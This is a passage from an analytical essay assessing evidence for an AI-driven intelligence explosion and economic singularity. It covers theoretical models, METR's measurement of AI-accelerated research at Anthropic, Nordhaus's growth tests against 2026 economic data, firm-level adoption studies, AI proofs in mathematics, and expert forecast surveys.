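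Infinitely many rounds can be over by some date only if they shrink fast enough. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps in a finite time. Rounds that shrink towards zero can still fail to meet it. If round *n* lasts 2/*n* years, the rounds take 2, 1, ⅔ and ½ years, and so on. Ten rounds then take nearly six years and a thousand take nearly 15, and the total eventually passes every limit.

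This does not appear in most growth models because improvement in them is continuous, with no delay between making an advance and benefiting from it. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) add a delay to the standard equation and reach a similar result. Any fixed delay, however short, keeps their model finite.

Generation times vary widely. An AI agent can rewrite the software around it in seconds, a better method for the main stage of training takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades. The fast loops affect only a small part of what makes an AI system good, so Ord expects them to run out of improvements quickly unless the slower loops also advance. He thinks each loop has some minimum duration, and that an explosion might therefore go through these phases:

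1. People do the research, and progress is exponential.
2. AI does more and more of it, and the rounds shorten from human speed towards machine speed. The growth rate rises, so progress is super-exponential.
3. The rounds can't get any shorter. If each one still multiplies capability by the same factor, progress is exponential again, but much faster than before.
4. Gains shrink as the technology approaches some limit, perhaps in its algorithms, chips or training data, and capability levels off.

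In the Solomonoff example, a three-month minimum would leave computers 32 times as fast after four years, and then 16 times faster each year until they reached a limit. Ord's argument therefore removes the infinity but not the reason for concern. He points out that if AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, a decade of progress would still take only a year.

### Chips for experiments

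Some researchers expect a shortage of chips to stop a software intelligence explosion before any of these limits matter, because laboratories need chips to test ideas as well as to run AI researchers. "Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?" (2025), by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, uses data for 2014 to 2024 from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek to estimate how easily research labour can replace computing power.

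Two reasonable versions of the calculation gave opposite answers. In one, all the computing power available for research counts equally, and labour replaces it easily, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) well above 1. The other assumes that useful experiments have to be close in size to the best current models. Those models have grown so much that the number of such experiments a laboratory can run has risen far more slowly than its computing power. On this assumption σ is close to zero, so labour and computing power are useful only together.

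Suppose thinking and experiments are equally important, and AI makes thinking a thousand times more plentiful while the stock of chips stays the same. Research output then rises about 270-fold if σ is 2, twofold if σ is 0.5, and not at all if σ is zero.

People who expect an explosion reply that better researchers need fewer experiments because they choose more promising ideas, stop failing runs early and learn more from small models. This is plausible, and good human researchers already do it. But small tests can mislead if an improvement shows its value only at large scale, which is how most past gains worked, according to Gundlach and colleagues. Their result also lowers the estimate of efficiency growth, so it counts against a software intelligence explosion in two ways.

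### Hours saved and tasks completed

AI laboratories have begun to publish figures on how much AI helps their own research. Some measure how much time AI saves staff, others measure how many tasks it completes, and a few measure whether the best models are improving faster. Only faster improvement in the best models would be direct evidence that AI research is speeding itself up.

Making engineers faster can speed up AI progress by much less. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay that predates the latest measurements, estimates that AI made engineers 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only about 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall gain is smaller because engineering is only part of research labour, and labour is only one input to better algorithms, alongside chips for experiments. Better algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of AI progress, with the rest coming from larger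 training runs and more data.

The evidence on how much time AI saves programmers is poor and getting worse. In METR's 2025 experiment, AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. METR (2026) then ran a new trial but concluded that the results were unreliable. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. They probably benefit most from it, so the trial likely understates the gains. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who volunteered, and it could not reliably measure the time spent by developers who ran several agents at once.

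The remaining evidence is people's own estimates of how much AI helps them. In a survey of 349 technical workers by METR (2026), respondents thought that AI made their work 2 times as valuable in March 2026, up from 1.3 times a year earlier. METR's own staff, who knew how wrong such impressions had been before, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Anthropic employees gave much higher estimates in informal Slack polls, where users of the company's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them quickly and one person's gain need not speed up the whole company. METR (2026) had already advised Anthropic to use bigger samples and more precise questions in its staff surveys.

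Figures on computer code are closer to a count of tasks completed, though a flawed one. METR (2026) calculated what an eightfold rise in code would mean for researchers at Anthropic. If coding used to take half their time, a standard formula implies that they would get about 2.8 times as much done (the square root of 8). If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the range is 2.3 to 2.7. The real gain may be lower still, since AI may use more code than a person would for the same job, and people now ask for code they wouldn't have thought worth writing before. A post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed for this reason that engineers' productivity would less than double even if AI wrote 90% of the code.

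Anthropic has also tried to measure tasks directly. In 2026, Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright of the Anthropic Institute divided the company's research and development on its models into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time spent on it and rated how far AI had automated it. This is better than counting code because it covers the whole research process. But, as Tadepalli notes, they published the totals but not the list of tasks or the individual ratings, so outsiders can't check or reuse them.

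*Research acceleration* (2026) describes how OpenAI measures success on the tasks its researchers give to AI agents. An AI classifier reviews sessions where it can establish what happened, judges whether the agent succeeded and estimates how long a person would have needed. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026 at several levels of difficulty, but more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours required at least one human intervention.

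These rates measure how often agents complete only the tasks that researchers chose to delegate. Researchers may not delegate tasks they expect an agent to fail, which would make the rates too high for research tasks in general. As agents improve, people also give them harder work, so the rates may understate how much better agents have become.

OpenAI's figures on usage don't show any of the three effects. By mid-August its agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour, and the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at list prices. Time an agent spends on a bad idea counts towards both figures, so Li and colleagues describe the 3.1 figure as an operational indicator and not an estimate of effective research labour. OpenAI was also running more experiments per researcher than ever before, but it had more computing power too. High-level planning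 made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote, and people still set the priorities and judged the results.

METR's time horizons were meant to provide a common scale for tasks completed, but that scale is nearly at its limit. Ord notes that the longest tasks in the current set take a person 16 hours, and that METR does not consider the set suitable for measuring anything longer. OpenAI's agents can already do some well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. METR has published an article on how the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. The trend behind Tadepalli's capability estimate will therefore be difficult to extend.

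Even with longer tests, an infinite time horizon would mean only that a model never failed at the kinds of task tested. Ord points out that such a model could still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples, and that another model might do the same tasks with far less computing power.

### Progress at the frontier

The best direct evidence about the pace of progress comes from a study that METR published on 5 November 2026, after 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data and staff. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's scores on an index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes METR's wider estimate that progress on well-defined tasks was about twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025, though the true figure could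 be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

METR was confident that training compute had not started growing faster, so larger training runs could not explain the change. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, but stressed that this figure was very uncertain. If the estimate is right, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level. Researchers were mostly using AI as an assistant. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic writes that it does not yet have a system that can design and develop its own successor without people.

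A 1.9-fold rise in the pace of progress is far below the 12-fold productivity gain that employees reported. That gap would be expected if waiting for experiments and doing tasks that AI does badly now take up more of the time. The rise is still larger than many informed people had predicted. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), AI experts gave a median 20% chance that progress would accelerate threefold by 2029, and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave 8%. Those forecasts used a different measure of progress, but the top of METR's range for late 2026 is already threefold.

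Outsiders have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research. METR does not accept payment from AI companies, though they give it access to their models. It was willing to criticise Anthropic, finding that the company's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

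The result also relies on newer, unreleased models, which is why METR's estimate is higher than Anthropic's previous estimate of 1.7. Zvi Mowshowitz regards the findings as alarming, but in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* he accepts that someone looking only at released models could see one jump, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise no change in the rate. An acceleration could therefore continue for months before anyone outside the laboratories could detect it.

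Progress has also sped up before without AI doing the research. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its capabilities index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around when developers began training models to reason at length before answering. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found an acceleration on three of four measures. A new training method can evidently double the pace of progress once. METR's comparison period starts in March 2024, so the more recent acceleration comes on top of that one, although METR warned that the earlier pace might have been unusually slow.

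The case for a feedback loop therefore depends mainly on METR's judgement that AI caused most of the doubling, and the evidence for that judgement is largely secret. The judgement is probably right. METR had no stake in the conclusion, it ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, and the change coincided with a steep rise in the work that laboratories hand to AI. But the loop may not double the pace again. In Ord's phases, this would be an early part of the super-exponential stage, and the data don't show how long that stage will last. METR saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that finding because it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the study. The study also didn't test whether a shortage of chips would slow progress, since Anthropic's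 stock of chips was growing throughout.

More data would help only slowly. Li and colleagues calculate how many separate improvements an observer would have to see to tell an explosion from steady exponential growth. Suppose each improvement raises capability by 10%, capability initially doubles about every four and a half months, and *r* is about 1.4. By their formula, even an observer who saw every improvement as it happened and knew the original pace exactly would need about 29 of them for a 5% chance of error. By then capability would have risen about 16-fold, and 11 of the roughly 17 months before it becomes infinite in their model would have passed. Real observers have only a few AI model releases and a disputed index, so a laboratory or government that waited for statistical proof would probably get it too late to use.

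## Whether AI is changing output, work and science

Outsiders can follow the wider economy much more easily than research inside AI laboratories, because governments publish figures for output, hours and pay every few months. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2017) worked out what such figures should look like if explosive growth were coming. He defines an economic singularity as the time when output starts growing by more than 20% a year.

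### Nordhaus's tests

In his model, an economy makes everything from labour and "information capital", meaning computers, software and similar equipment. The supply of labour hardly grows, while information capital keeps improving. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two, is below 1, the scarcity of labour limits growth, and computers earn a shrinking share of income however good they become. If σ is above 1, firms keep replacing labour with computers until the economy consists almost entirely of computers that help to make more computers, and growth has no upper limit.

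Nordhaus ran a simulation with σ at 1.25, a fixed supply of labour and machines that improve by 10% a year. Growth exploded after about 70 years. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* points out that growth accelerates in this model even though the rate of innovation is constant. The model covers machines replacing workers but leaves out the feedback loop in which better AI speeds up AI research.

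The simulated explosion takes so long because income shifts slowly from labour to capital when σ is only a little above 1. Growth passes 20% when capital receives about 80% of income. For capital's share to reach that level from 40%, the ratio of capital's income to labour's has to rise sixfold, from 2:3 to 4:1. That ratio is proportional to effective capital per worker raised to the power (σ − 1)/σ. The exponent is 0.2 here, so effective capital per worker has to increase about 7,800-fold. If σ were 2, it would have to increase only 36-fold.

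Nordhaus looked for six signs of an approaching singularity in American data up to about 2015. The last column of the table adds more recent figures.

| Sign | Nordhaus's result | Recent figures |
|---|---|---|
| Machines replace labour easily (σ above 1) | Unclear, since σ is close to 1 | 0.3 to 0.7 in most studies that Jones and Tonetti cite |
| Productivity growth rises | No | Output per hour grew 3.2% in 2024, 2.3% in 2025 and 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026 |
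| Capital's share of income rises | Yes, slowly | 47% in non-farm business, the highest since at least 1947 |
| Capital grows ever faster than output | No | Three quarters of double-digit growth in business investment |
| Information technology's share of capital rises | Yes, slowly | Business spending on equipment growing at 21.8% a year |
| Productivity speeds up outside information technology | No | Manufacturing output per hour growing at 0.3% a year |

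The last sign was Nordhaus's answer to Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, who argued that official statistics were missing an explosion of productivity in Silicon Valley. Nordhaus replied that unmeasured improvements in business technology would still show up in the productivity of the companies that use it. If better software lets an airline carry more passengers with the same aircraft and crew, the airline's productivity rises even if nobody measures the software correctly.

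Nordhaus extended the trends in the two signs that were present and found that the economy was still about a century or more from the threshold. A forum discussion of the paper, *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, lists two further signs from another version. The prices of capital goods should fall faster and faster, but outside computing they were falling slowly. Wage growth should also speed up, because output in the model grows so fast that even labour's tiny share of it is worth more every year. Instead, wage growth was slowing.

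He also checked whether consumers were shifting spending towards the products that improve fastest, which would raise average growth. Across 89 categories of spending since 1929, the products whose prices fell fastest tended to take a slightly smaller share of spending. This lowered consumption growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

### The figures for 2026

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). An annual rate is how much output would grow if the quarter's pace lasted a whole year, so output rose by about 1.1% in those three months. One quarter of fast growth is weak evidence that the trend has changed. Growth reached 4.4% in the third quarter of 2025, then fell to 0.5% in the fourth, according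 to the Bureau's *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026). Growth for 2025 as a whole was 2.1%, and in September the Federal Reserve expected 2.3% for 2026, according to MFD.RU's *ВВП США в III квартале вырос на 4.3%* (2026).

Productivity is a better guide than total output, which can rise just because people work more hours. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that output per hour outside farming grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter but was only 2.1% higher than a year earlier. The table, which includes the revised figures for 2024 and 2025 from Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026), shows that productivity growth slowed during the years when firms took up AI.

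The longer comparison is more favourable. Productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019. If that continues, Gordon will lose his bet that it would average no more than 1.8% in the 2020s. AI can't explain all of the improvement, because few firms used it for several of those years. These figures also measure output per hour, which rises when firms buy more equipment for each worker. Nordhaus's test uses total factor productivity, which removes that effect, so recent growth would probably look weaker by his measure, given the investment boom.

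Real hourly pay rose by just 1.0% over the year, nothing like the wage explosion in his simulation.

Labour's share of income looks more like what his model predicts. Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026) reports that pay and benefits fell to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, and that 2026 may be the first full year since 1929 in which they are below half. A narrower measure, for businesses outside farming, was 53.0%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026) put this measure even lower in the previous quarter, but the bureau must since have revised that figure upwards.

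Nordhaus counted all income that doesn't go to labour as capital's share, so that share is now 47% on the narrower measure. If it rose by 0.47 percentage points a year, the pace he found for the years after 2000, it would reach 80% in about 70 years, close to his original estimate of 2100. Even at a full point a year, it would take 33 years.

AI didn't start the decline in labour's share of income. Karabarbounis (2023), in *Perspectives on the Labor Share*, found that by 2022 the share was already at its lowest since the Great Depression, before businesses could have made much use of chatbots. He discusses changes in technology and in product, labour and capital markets as possible causes, and relates the decline to higher mark-ups, industries dominated by fewer firms, and globalisation. AI may have contributed to the recent fall, but labour's share also falls when a firm raises its prices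 and keeps the profit, just as it does when a firm replaces its workers.

Information technology is harder to judge, because its price and quantity move in opposite directions. The cost of a standard computation fell by 53% a year from 1940 to 2014, yet computers and other information-processing equipment fell from 4.5% of the capital stock in 1990 to 3.7% in 2012. Software's share rose from 0.7% to 1.6%. If the price of computing halves, its share of firms' spending falls by a quarter if they buy 50% more of it, and rises by half if they buy three times as much. Information technology can therefore pass Nordhaus's test only if firms' purchases grow enough to outweigh the fall in prices.

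The AI boom may be producing such an increase. Khaleej Times' *US economy roars ahead in third quarter, inflation remains high in October* (2026) reports equipment spending growing at its fastest pace since 2020. But firms can buy computers expecting to replace labour profitably and later find they were wrong, as telephone companies did after laying too much fibre-optic cable in the 1990s. A rising share would be more convincing if it lasted after investors had seen the returns.

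### Building AI and using it

National accounts count a data centre as output while companies are building it, whether or not anyone later makes good use of it. A large part of AI's visible effect on growth in 2026 comes from this construction. Freedom Bunker's *Q3 GDP Revised Sharply Higher To 4.3%* (2026), a blog post, breaks down the third quarter's growth as follows.

| Part of spending | Contribution to growth, percentage points |
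|---|---|
| Consumers | 2.78 |
| Fixed investment | 2.10 |
| Business inventories | 1.64 |
| Government | 0.97 |
| Exports minus imports | −3.21 |

The post credits investment, including inventories, with 87% of the growth. That is misleading, because many of the machines are imported. Suppose a company spends $100 million on a data centre, including $60 million on imported servers. Investment rises by $100 million and imports by $60 million, so American output rises by only $40 million. In the third quarter, rising imports of all kinds took about 2.6 percentage points off growth. The figures don't show how much of that was AI equipment, so nobody can calculate AI's precise contribution from them.

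Construction also has to keep increasing to add to growth. If the company spends another $100 million the following year, the spending keeps output higher but adds nothing to growth. If the company stops building, output falls by $40 million, even if the finished data centre is running at full capacity.

AI also affects output through share prices. According to Khaleej Times, richer households did most of the extra consumer spending, and rising share prices had made them wealthier before AI shares fell. This spending depends on what investors think AI will be worth, so it could disappear without any change in what AI can do.

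Growth from using AI, by contrast, should appear as more output per hour in hospitals, banks and shops, and it can continue after construction stops. To find it, economists have to study the firms that have adopted AI.

### What happens inside firms

Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports results from the US Census Bureau's regular survey of hundreds of thousands of businesses. In September 2023, 3.7% of businesses said they had used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks, and by late 2025 about 10% did. The figure then rose to about 18%, but only because the bureau broadened its question to cover any business function. When the bureau asked between November 2025 and February 2026 how AI had affected total employment over six months, 2.3% of answers reported an increase, 2.0% a decrease and 95.7% no change. Two years earlier, 94.6% had reported no change, so effects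 on employment had not become more common as more businesses used AI.

The broadest international evidence comes from *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of firms used AI, but nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years. The executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Business Standard's *AI's productivity promise remains elusive for 90% executives, study finds* puts the average reported productivity gain at 0.29% over the three years, or about 0.1% a year.

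In that survey, 78% of American firms used AI, more than four times the Census figure. The surveys differ in their questions and samples, and a firm can truthfully say it uses AI after trying a chatbot once. Both surveys found small effects, though executives may not notice a gain of one or two per cent, and few firms measure what AI alone contributes.

The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years. American executives expected a productivity gain of about 2.3%. These effects are much larger than those they had seen so far, but still less than one percentage point a year.

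Payroll records measure employment without relying on people's impressions. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) combines an official Danish survey of technology use with a register of every wage payment in the country. It compares each firm's later employment with its trend in 2021 and 2022. By late 2025, employment at firms that first used AI in 2023 had fallen 11% further below its earlier trend than employment at similar firms that did not use AI.

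The whole gap came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent employees, which hired fewer people rather than dismissing staff. At adopting firms, employment was about 25% below trend in the occupations most exposed to AI and 7% below in other occupations. Wages were unaffected. But these firms employ too few people to affect total Danish employment, and AI adoption accounted for only about a quarter of the job losses in exposed industries.

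The study does not claim that AI caused the gap, since firms may have adopted AI as part of a plan to manage with fewer people. The projected trend is also weak because it is based on only two years of data, 2021 and 2022, which were years of recovery from the pandemic. A firm that grew unusually fast in those years would fall below its projected path when its growth returned to normal, with or without AI.

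An American study of more than 21,000 firms finds the opposite. Big Technology's *Heavy AI Adoption Linked To More Hiring, Not Layoffs, New Data Shows* reports that companies that invested heavily in AI increased their workforce by 10% over the next two years, and their entry-level staff by 12%. Ramp, which provides company payment cards, did the study with Revelio Labs, a workforce data company. Many of the adopters were start-ups whose investors expected them to grow, and even heavy users spent an average of only $33.67 per employee a month on AI. Such a small sum seems unlikely to have caused a 10% increase in staff. The Danish study is more persuasive because it compares each firm with its own past, but neither study can show what AI would do to a typical firm.

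National hiring figures are also hard to interpret. American employers created 584,000 jobs in 2025, down from 2 million in 2024. UA.News' *Labor's share of US output falls to record 52.8%* (2026) cites an economist who blames automation for displacing some workers. But the same article also attributes slow growth in the labour force to a drop in foreign-born workers, whose number had fallen by at least 1.1 million since January 2025 as immigration policy tightened. In November 2026, new claims for unemployment benefit were at a 57-year low, which would be surprising if firms were replacing large numbers of staff.

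Randomised trials can separate the effect of AI from existing differences between the firms or workers that choose to use it and those that don't. "The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work" (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three trials with 4,867 software developers and found that access to an AI coding assistant increased the number of tasks they completed by 26%, with a wide margin of error. In METR's much smaller trial, AI slowed experienced programmers down, which shows how much the effect depends on the people and the work.

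"Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI" (Dillon et al., 2025) reports a trial that randomly gave some of 7,137 office workers at 66 firms an AI assistant built into their email, meeting and writing software. In the second half of the six-month trial, workers who used the assistant spent two hours less on email each week. The trial found no change in how much other work they did or in the kinds of task they took on. Workers can answer email faster on their own, but they need the agreement of colleagues and managers to change who does what. This result helps explain how individuals can save time with AI while their firms report no gain.

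### An abrupt change in mathematics

Mathematics changed within months. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts in which an unreleased model solved or made progress on 372 problems. The next day it withdrew three of the manuscripts over a sign error ("OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...", Retraction Watch, October 2026). Mowshowitz writes in "New Math from OpenAI" (October 2026) that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt for each. The model solved or made progress on about 9% of them, which is extraordinary for open research problems.

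The results OpenAI released that day included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate methods is extremely hard. In "The Mathocalypse", Scott Aaronson (October 2026) quotes Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof introduces a completely new construction. On 2 December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper by its model Claude that settled the invariant subspace problem, a question about infinite-dimensional spaces that had been open for decades. "Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?" (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026) reports that Claude's paper gives a counterexample and that a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

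"What does authorship mean in the age of AI?" (Quanta Magazine, November 2026) reported that by late November, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed a contribution from AI. The share of US businesses using AI took more than two years to rise from under 4% to about 10%, according to the Census Bureau.

Institutions responded within the same academic year. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions for each of its previous two editions. For 2027, its programme committee limited authors to five submissions each, made the submissions public and required a video in which an author explains the work ("STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies", 2026). Even so, the conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November. Lance Fortnow's "How Will We Judge?" (November 2026) describes how a group of theory professors urged hiring committees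 to consider no more than three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, and to test how well candidates understand them.

These rules show that mathematics has its own bottleneck. Proofs have become much easier to produce, but people still need time to understand them. In "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics" (September 2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners accepted that AI could solve major problems but argued that the real goal is understanding, for which solutions are only a proxy. By that standard, progress has sped up much less than it would seem from the number of problems solved.

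### The queue for the laboratory

Scientists who work with physical things have also taken up AI quickly, with different results. "AI in Science: Early Insights" (Codreanu and colleagues, September 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they thought it saved them almost seven hours a week. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25% said it had shrunk. The researchers, from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, concluded that the bottleneck was moving to later stages such as testing and checking.

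The seven hours saved may be too high, because the figure comes from the scientists' own estimates and Google sells AI. The reported backlog is less likely to be wishful thinking, because it is unwelcome.

Suppose a laboratory can test ten ideas a year and its scientists think of twelve, so the backlog grows by two a year. If AI doubles the number of ideas to 24, the laboratory still tests only ten. The backlog then grows by 14 a year, and the laboratory makes no extra discoveries.

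AI can still help if it improves the choice of what to test. If one idea in ten normally works and AI raises that to two in ten, the same laboratory makes twice as many discoveries from the same number of experiments. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) makes a similar case. It accepts that physical experiments can remain the slowest step, but argues that AI can improve the design of the next experiment by comparing earlier results with new hypotheses on a scale no individual could manage. This is a good reason to expect faster science, though the gain is limited because the success rate cannot rise above ten in ten.

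Hands-on work has so far benefited less. In "Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology" (February 2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices in a real laboratory to work with or without AI models. Access to the models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. Newer models might help more, but a novice with perfect instructions still has to learn to handle the equipment.

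Mathematics could change faster than biology, mainly because its results are easier to check. According to the Xena Project's "...and the proof is checked in Lean" (November 2026), about 45% of OpenAI's October papers came with code that a computer could use to verify the proof. An AI system can therefore try an argument, find the mistake and try again, using only computing time. A biologist who wants to know whether a compound slows a tumour has to grow cells, wait and repeat the experiment, and a computer can't shorten the time cells take to divide.

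Mathematicians also need almost nobody's permission and can post a proof the day they finish it, whereas a new drug has to wait for trials and approval. These differences suggest that other fields could change abruptly if they resemble mathematics. Parts of software and theoretical computer science do resemble it, since a program or proof can often check the work. Drug development resembles it only in the design of molecules, and nursing hardly at all.

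However, a field whose results are easy to check may still matter little to the economy. There are few mathematicians and they sell very little, so AI could do all of their research without visibly raising national output.

### What flat figures can rule out

The economic figures rule out an explosion of output already under way. If AI had added three percentage points to American productivity growth over the past year, everything else would have had to reduce output per hour by nearly 1%, and there is no sign of such a fall in the record. Claims that the singularity has begun are therefore wrong if they are about the economy. They might still be right about AI research, which employs too few people for a doubling of its pace to affect the economic totals.

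These figures are much weaker evidence about the next decade. If AI now adds 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth, roughly what executives reported, and its contribution doubles every year, it would add 0.8 points after three years, still less than the fall in productivity growth between 2024 and 2026. It would add 3.2 points after five years and over 25 after eight, past Nordhaus's threshold. Today's statistics are therefore consistent both with a singularity in eight years and with a contribution that stays at 0.1 points for ever, though no survey has yet shown that the contribution is doubling.

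Nordhaus's projections are open to the same objection, because he extended slow trends in a straight line even though his own model produces curves that turn sharply upwards. One commenter in the forum discussion of his paper complained that it relied on only a little short-term data and an "opinionated" model. The commenter still took the tests as some evidence against an early singularity, since periods of fast or slow growth tend to persist. That seems fair, because the tests would have detected machines gradually replacing labour across the economy, but would give little warning of a sudden change in what machines can do.

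Real gains might also be missing from the totals for ordinary reasons. Firms may still be in the early dip of the J-curve, or weak links may be holding output back. The Danish results also show that a sizeable effect in firms that adopt AI can fail to show up in national employment.

National accounts omit some benefits. If a free chatbot helps a patient understand a diagnosis, measured output doesn't rise, and it may fall if the patient cancels an appointment. But these unmeasured benefits would have to be enormous to hide explosive growth. Suppose consumers' digital services make up 2.5% of the economy and improve by ten percentage points a year more than statisticians record. Official figures would then understate annual growth by 0.25 percentage points, which is one-eightieth of the 20% a year that Nordhaus was looking for.

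## How much weight the forecasts deserve

The economic figures fit very different futures, so readers need other evidence to judge the forecasts. It helps to know how much informed people disagree and about what, how earlier forecasts turned out, and what each forecast has to assume.

### What 560 people expected

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The questions took eight hours on average. Respondents first gave odds for three levels of AI ability in 2030:

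- **Slow:** AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and AI researchers finish years of work in months or days.

These definitions describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as people, not how widely people use it. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 13%, and the public gave it 18%. The AI experts were hardly bolder than the economists, giving moderate and rapid progress a combined 62% against 61%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's plain-language summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*.

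Respondents then forecast American growth. The table gives each group's median forecast in per cent a year, with the median low and high estimates (10th and 90th percentiles) in brackets.

| Group | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, if rapid | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 3.5 (1.0–7.0) |
| AI experts | 2.5 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 5.3 (2.3–9.3) |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 4.0 (1.0–7.0) |
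| Public | 2.4 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 4.5 (2.5–7.1) |

In *How fast is AI going to develop?*, the investment writer Klement reads the results as showing that slow progress would hardly change growth and that moderate progress would add 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points over the first five years. Klement concludes that experts largely agree on a moderate effect at best. That is true of the medians but not of the ranges, which run from near-stagnation to growth that would double the economy in ten years.

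Most of the disagreement is about AI's economic effects. Telling economists that AI progress will be rapid raises their median forecast for 2025–29 by 0.8 points, but their low and high estimates for that scenario are still 4.3 points apart. Karger and colleagues broke down the long-run forecasts statistically and confirmed that experts disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about whether it would arrive.

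The survey is a poor guide to the chance of an explosion. Only about 3% of the experts contacted completed it. When the researchers pooled the answers, they counted any growth forecast above 10% as 10%, which removes the cases that matter most here. The last answers came in eight months before AI's results in mathematics and nine months before METR's study of Anthropic, so the 14% figure for rapid progress is probably out of date. The economists' 3.5% forecast for the late 2040s is also surprisingly low for an economy that has had about twenty years to adopt machines that are better than people at most tasks.

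### Three economies in 2030

The $44 trillion that Jack Clark presented in Bangkok comes from a model by five economists, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*. Korinek helped to write the paper that got explosive growth from automating 13% of tasks, and Jones is the economist of weak links, so the model is partly a meeting of two camps. It has three scenarios. The dollar figures, at 2025 prices, appear in Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*

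| Scenario | US output in 2030 | Above the path without AI | Growth in the final year | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | $34.1 trillion | 1.6% | 2.4% | 3.9% |
| Substantial | $36.3 trillion | 8.3% | 5.4% | 4.6% |
| Extreme | $44.4 trillion | 32.4% | 15.4% | 11.9% |

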